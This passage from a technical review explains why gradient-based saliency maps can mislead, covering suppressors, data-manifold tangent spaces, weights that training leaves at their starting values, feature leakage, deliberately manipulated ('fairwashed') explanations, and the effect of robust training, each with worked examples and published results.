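PatternLocal needs enough training data near each input, which may be unavailable when data are scarce or private. It also needs images that line up, so that a given pixel or superpixel means roughly the same thing in each. Gjølbye and colleagues expected this to hold for standardised medical scans but possibly not for ordinary photographs. The published version of their paper adds a test on EEG recordings of imagined movements. The explanations were physiologically plausible, which is weaker evidence than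 a match with a known signal.

### From tetrominoes to photographs

These benchmarks show that correlated noise can distort gradient-based explanations of trained nonlinear networks, but not how often this happens in natural images. The networks are small, there are only two classes, and the noise is smoother and more regular than a real scene. Clark and colleagues acknowledged in the XAI-TRIS study that the shapes in the rigid task also had to be unusually conspicuous before the networks could learn them. Their photographic backgrounds are more realistic, and average heatmaps tended to be noisier there, but the object to detect was still a tetromino.

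In their 2026 watermark study, Clark and colleagues trained networks on three versions of a dataset of 9,600 real photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to identify the class. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it could act only as a suppressor. The third had no watermarks. They measured how much importance five methods, including the DeConvNet, gave to the watermark's area in test images with and without the watermark.

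All five methods highlighted the watermark whenever it was present, even for networks trained on images without one. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in importance, while its role in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector. But the networks had learned different things. When the watermark stopped predicting the class, the score of the network that relied on it fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

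Networks trained with the uninformative watermark did not highlight it much more than networks trained without it. They should have if suppression were the main source of false importance in photographs, so conspicuous edges mattered more on these images. But this was a weak test of suppression, because training with the watermark raised the score on images with that watermark only from 0.87 to 0.89, which suggests that the networks gained little from cancelling it.

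A benchmark's result also depends on how it defines the signal. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), which covers binary images, time series and tables, defines the importance of part of an input as the effect that changing it has on the model's prediction. Such a benchmark would count the suppressor in the two-channel example as important, so it would favour the gradient over the pattern.

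## Whether a whole network's gradient follows the data

The VGG16 test by Kindermans and colleagues examined neurons one at a time, and the tetromino benchmarks used artificial images, but a saliency map shows the gradient of a whole network at a real image. Researchers test whether that gradient points in a direction in which images vary by comparing it with an estimate of the data manifold. The gradient can fail this test even without a distractor, because training may leave parts of the gradient at their random starting values.

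### The data manifold and its tangent space

A greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static, and handwritten digits occupy a thin, curved surface within it, called the data manifold. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and still look realistic. For a digit, these include slanting it or thickening its strokes, but not brightening a single pixel in the corner.

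A pattern is a direction in which the data change, so it lies in the tangent space at the given image. Under the gradient-direction assumption, a whole network's gradient points along the pattern, so it lies in that tangent space too.

A gradient can lie in the tangent space without pointing along the pattern. The two-channel recordings (s + d, d) fill the whole plane, so their tangent space contains every direction, including the filter (1, −1). This filter passes the test perfectly although it is 45° from the pattern. Comparing a gradient with the tangent space can reveal that the gradient points out of the data, but not that it cancels a distractor within the data.

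### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Suppose a linear model y = w·x trains by gradient descent on the squared error (y − t)², where t is the target. The gradient of this error with respect to the weights is 2(y − t)x, so each step adds a multiple of the training input x to w. After any number of steps on N examples, the weights are

w = w(0) + c1 x(1) + … + cN x(N)

where w(0) contains the random initial weights and the c's are numbers. Now take a direction u at right angles to every training input. All the products u·x(i) are zero, which leaves u·w = u·w(0). Training never changes this component of the weights.

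If the inputs average zero, these directions are exactly the ones in which the training data never vary. But a pixel with the same non-zero value in every image acts as a second bias, and training does change its weight.

If the brain recording has a third channel that duplicates the first, so that x3 = x1, the data never vary along (1, 0, −1). Each training step adds the same amount to w1 and w3, so their difference keeps its initial value. Training determines only the sum w1 + w3, which must be 1, and w2, which must be −1.

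| Initial w1 − w3 | Trained weights | Fraction of the gradient's length in the tangent space |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | (1.2, −1, −0.2) | 0.78 |
| −2 | (−0.5, −1, 1.5) | 0.65 |
| 0 | (0.5, −1, 0.5) | 1.00 |

The three models give identical outputs for every recording, but the sign of each duplicated channel's weight differs between the first two. Haufe's formula gives the pattern (1, 0, 1) for all three, because multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix removes any component along a direction in which the data don't vary.

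Directions with a little variance cause a milder version of the problem. Along a principal axis with variance λ, each step of size η multiplies the remaining error in the weights by about 1 − ηλ. A thousand steps of size 0.1 remove almost all of the initial error along an axis with variance 1, but only 1% of it along an axis with variance 0.0001.

The derivation extends to the first layer of a neural network, where each update to a hidden neuron's weights is also a multiple of the input. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyses this case for data in a linear subspace, with only the first layer trained. The network's gradient with respect to its input is a weighted sum of the first-layer weight vectors, so it includes their components perpendicular to the subspace, which training leaves unchanged.

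*Minnorm training* (2018) examines the same "frozen subspace" in three-layer linear networks with 300 hidden units and 150 training examples. With so few examples, new data can vary in directions that the training inputs never covered, so the initial weights left in those directions harm predictions as well as explanations. An algorithm that searches for the smallest weights that fit the data removed these leftover weights. Networks trained with it eventually performed as well as a linear model with no weights in those directions.

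Convolutional filters are less prone to exact freezing because they process small patches, and patches from photographs vary at least slightly in every direction. The same should apply to a vision transformer, whose first layer multiplies each image patch by a learned matrix. Fine detail varies little in both cases, so the weights for it would still learn slowly.

### Gradients from repeated training runs

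In the 2023 conference paper *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much the gradient depends on a network's random starting weights. They trained 30 copies of the image classifier ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, each from different random weights. The copies' accuracies ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each image, Woerl and colleagues divided the length of the average gradient by the total standard deviation across copies. This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the variation between copies was about 1.7 times as large as the average gradient. Across three architectures and two data sets, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. For some images, the regions highlighted by two copies hardly overlapped.

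Woerl and colleagues suggested that the cause was amplified numerical noise or training that ends in different solutions. Frozen weights probably contribute, but two results suggest they are not the main source. First, when all copies started from the same weights and differed only in random choices during training, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. If the gradients' average squared length stayed the same, the starting weights accounted for only about an eighth of the variance. Second, simple linear models had the least noise, even though the derivation of frozen weights applies most directly to them. Adding depth, ReLUs or max-pooling increased the noise, while widening the layers reduced it.

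More elaborate explanation methods did not reliably improve on the plain gradient. SHAP had a lower ratio, 0.25 to 0.42. Integrated gradients did somewhat better than the gradient but stayed below 1. Grad-CAM at the top layer, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional features, did best, with a ratio of 0.8 to 3.2.

Averaging the gradients of independently trained networks reduces the noise by a factor equal to the square root of their number, or about 5.5 for thirty networks. In the three-channel example, averaging over many initial weights with mean zero gives (0.5, −1, 0.5). This removes the arbitrary difference between the duplicated channels but keeps the full weight on the heartbeat channel.

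Frozen weights should matter most when there are far more inputs than examples. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) describes such a case, with molecular measurements from 13 coral samples. When networks were trained on the same samples from different random seeds, the features selected by gradient size overlapped no more than random selections, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06. The index was higher, at 0.13 to 0.30, for networks with the same initial weights but partly different training samples. A t-test selected the same features for every seed.

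Coarser comparisons can be stable even when individual maps are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their contribution and correlates the rankings of different models. These correlations changed little across training seeds for the classifiers ResNet50 and InceptionV3.

### How much of the gradient lies in the tangent space

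Variation between networks doesn't show whether their gradients point out of the data. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. Nobody knows the true manifold of a set of photographs, so they constructed data sets for which they could calculate it.

They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Ten numbers were enough for handwritten digits. They then generated new digits by feeding random numbers into the decoder, the half of the network that reconstructs images. The rates at which a generated image changes with each of its ten numbers span its tangent space exactly. For harder images, they used the autoencoder's reconstructions of real ones.

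After training a classifier on these images, they projected its gradient onto the tangent space and divided the length of the projection by the length of the gradient. A random direction in d dimensions has an expected fraction of about √(k/d) in a k-dimensional tangent space, which is 0.1 for the digits. The results for digits were:

| Explanation | Fraction of length in the tangent space | Fraction of squared length |
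|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 1% |
| Gradient, standard training | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gradient times input, standard training | 0.40 | 16% |
| Gradient, adversarial training | 0.68 | 46% |

The standard gradient is clearly related to the data, but 90% of its squared length lies in directions off the manifold. For the CIFAR-10 photographs in the user study, the fraction of the gradient along the manifold averaged 0.27, compared with about 0.22 expected by chance.

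In the user study, participants compared images without being told that these were explanations. In 600 comparisons of digit explanations, they chose the component in the tangent space as more structured 580 times and the remaining component never. This result is partly expected, because any combination of directions in which digits vary has some structure, and Bordt and colleagues noted that even random tangent directions look structured. When participants compared two complete explanations of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger fraction in the tangent space 315 times and the other 143 times. For photographs, they judged by 217 to 36 that gradient times input highlighted the object better than the gradient did. This comparison is confounded, because multiplying by the input copies some of the photograph into the explanation.

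The fraction also changed during training, rising quickly from the chance level and then falling as the network fitted the labels more closely. Frozen weights alone can't explain the fall. The curvature of the manifold may be involved, because a combination of training inputs need not lie in the tangent space at any particular image. For example, points on a circle span the whole plane, although the tangent at each point is a single line.

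High accuracy does not guarantee that a network's gradient follows the data. Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that lie in the data's tangent space for almost half of the inputs and at right angles to it for almost half. They proposed alignment with the tangent space as a necessary condition for an explanation but not a sufficient one, because a random tangent direction meets it without containing any information about the model.

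### Features from other images

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the gradient without estimating a manifold. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size and made two versions of the data set, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked. They then trained new networks on each version and compared their accuracies. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the highest-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

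For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it did worse whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. A simpler network trained on Fashion-MNIST's clothing images did no better than random rankings, but one trained on photographs of house numbers passed. Adversarially trained networks passed on all four data sets, and stronger adversarial training widened the gap in accuracy. The test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, so it doesn't directly show which pixels the original network used.

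To remove this doubt, Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 and one with a meaningless square pattern. The digit appeared at random in the top or bottom block. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the meaningless block almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues called the highlighting of the meaningless block feature leakage, because the gradient at one image also highlights places where the signal appears in other images.

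A simplified version of their data shows that this failure differs from the ones covered so far. Each input has ten entries. One of the first five, the signal, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine entries are zero. A standard network's gradient has the same size at each of the first five positions and is zero at the other five. When the signal is in position 2, the gradient is therefore still proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

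Neither frozen weights nor suppressors cause this. For a linear model with these weights, Haufe's formula gives a pattern in the same direction as the filter, but one pattern for all inputs can't show where the signal is in a particular input. Projecting the gradient onto the span of the data wouldn't help either, because the gradient already lies in it. Shah and colleagues proved that a classifier with this gradient exists among very wide networks with one hidden layer that separate the classes by the largest margin. In their experiments, adversarial training concentrated the gradient on the correct position.

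### Different gradients for the same outputs

Since the data leave some components of the gradient undetermined, someone can choose them deliberately. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrated this with a bank that decides on loans using gender and income. The weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank now adds the tax paid as a third input. If tax is always 0.4 times income, then 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, and adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision. The weights for gender, income and tax become

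(0.9, 400.1, −1000)

and an explanation based on them suggests that only the financial inputs matter.

Anders and colleagues proved a general version for curved manifolds. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space, then for any classifier and any chosen picture, there is another classifier with the same outputs on the data and a gradient close to that picture. When the gradient and the picture are scaled to stay within ±0.5, the mean squared error between them is at most d/D, which would be about 0.01 for the generated digits. The proof extends the classifier beyond the manifold with freely chosen slopes in the perpendicular directions.

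To show that this works in practice, they trained networks both to match an existing classifier's outputs and to produce explanations in the shape of the number 42. They used VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and smaller convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The explanations closely resembled the target, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The outputs matched only approximately, which is expected if real images don't lie exactly on a manifold.

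These networks were trained to produce misleading explanations, so they don't show how large such errors normally are. They do show that correct outputs on the data are no evidence that the gradient describes the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* extends the warning to LIME and SHAP, which query a model with altered inputs. If those inputs lie off the manifold, a discriminatory model can behave differently on them, which hides its bias.

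The remedy that Anders and colleagues proposed is to project the gradient onto the tangent space. Two models with the same outputs on the manifold must also have the same rates of change along it, so their projected gradients are identical. In the loan example, both the original and the manipulated weights become

(0.90, 0.09, 0.03)

and gender is again the dominant input.

In practice, the tangent space has to be estimated. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images were too far apart for this, so they used an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They considered the approach computationally demanding and challenging for larger data sets such as ImageNet. The projected explanations were less noisy and harder to manipulate, even for an adversary who trained against the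 projection.

Projection does not correct for distractors. In the three-channel example, it turns every row of the table into (0.5, −1, 0.5), while the pattern is (1, 0, 1). Projection keeps every direction in which the data vary and weights them equally. Haufe's formula keeps the same directions but weights each by its variance, which removes the suppressor.

### Why robust training changes the gradient

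Training a network on noisy or adversarially perturbed images makes its gradients look more like the objects in the images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attributed this to off-manifold robustness: the output changes less when an input moves off the data manifold than along it.

For small noise, this is equivalent to the gradient lying mostly in the tangent space. The gradient g is the sum of a part g_on in the tangent space and a part g_off at right angles to it. Noise with variance σ² in every direction produces a mean squared change in the output of σ²(g·g), of which the off-manifold noise contributes σ²(g_off·g_off). The off-manifold share of the mean squared change is therefore g_off's share of the gradient's squared length.

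It may seem odd that training with noise should favour the manifold, because the noise is equally strong in all directions. Training with a little noise acts like a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

λ(g·g) = λ(g_on·g_on) + λ(g_off·g_off)

The network needs g_on to distinguish the classes, so reducing it increases the training error, while reducing g_off does not. In the three-channel example, a small penalty therefore removes the difference between the duplicated channels and leaves the useful weights nearly unchanged. Adversarial training also favours short gradients, because the worst perturbation of length ε changes a linear model's output by ε times the length of w.

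Srinivas and colleagues tested this on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space. As they strengthened robust training, the networks' sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant at first. With still stronger robust training, that fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. They also compared the gradients with the direction that most increases an image's probability under a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The two were most similar at intermediate levels of robustness, where the networks were still accurate.

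They acknowledged having no rigorous proof that robust training has this effect in deep networks. Feature leakage is a partly different explanation for the same improvement. The two explanations overlap for the block images. No image in that data has two digits, so adding a second digit moves an image off the manifold, and a network that ignores the second digit is robust to that change. Shah and colleagues left open how adversarial training reduces leakage.

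### Robustness and suppressors

Srinivas and colleagues also made the stronger claim that the gradient of the best possible classifier highlights only the signal. They defined the distractor as the pixels that are jointly independent of the class. In the two-channel example, channel 2 meets this definition, yet the best filter gives it a weight of −1.

Their proof assumes that the class doesn't affect how the data's log probability changes with a distractor pixel. For a class label y that depends on the brain signal, however, the probability of a recording is

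p(x1, x2 | y) = p(x2) · p(x1 | x2, y)

Because x2 is independent of the class, y drops out of the first factor. The second factor still contains both x2 and y, because knowing the heartbeat changes what can be inferred about the class from channel 1. The claim therefore needs a further condition, such as independence between the signal pixels and the distractor pixels within each class.

They also argue that in a linear model, the best weight for an input uncorrelated with the label is zero. Channel 2 is again a counterexample, since the prediction is much worse without it.

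Their experiment doesn't test this case. They placed the letter A above or below a handwritten digit and found that an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and that this gap was wider than in a standard network. The letter never overlapped the digit, so the network had no contamination to cancel. Robust training may reduce a suppressor's weight by penalizing large weights, as noise does for a single filter, but the network then lets some of the distractor through.

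*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes that would alter a classification, on the grounds that these networks' gradients follow the manifold. There is some reason for caution, since Bordt and colleagues found in their digit measurements that more than half of the squared gradient still pointed off the manifold after adversarial training.

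*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class. The two sets of directions aligned no better than chance for standard networks, and only slightly better than chance for the most robust ones. This is evidence against the idea that robust networks have learned the shape of the natural image manifold. It is weaker evidence against the claim about gradients, because a network that ignores off-manifold changes would still assign an image to the same class after a large change in those directions.

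The measurements by Bordt, Shah, Anders, Srinivas, Woerl and their colleagues all come from fully connected or convolutional networks. Woerl and colleagues named vision transformers as a subject for future work.
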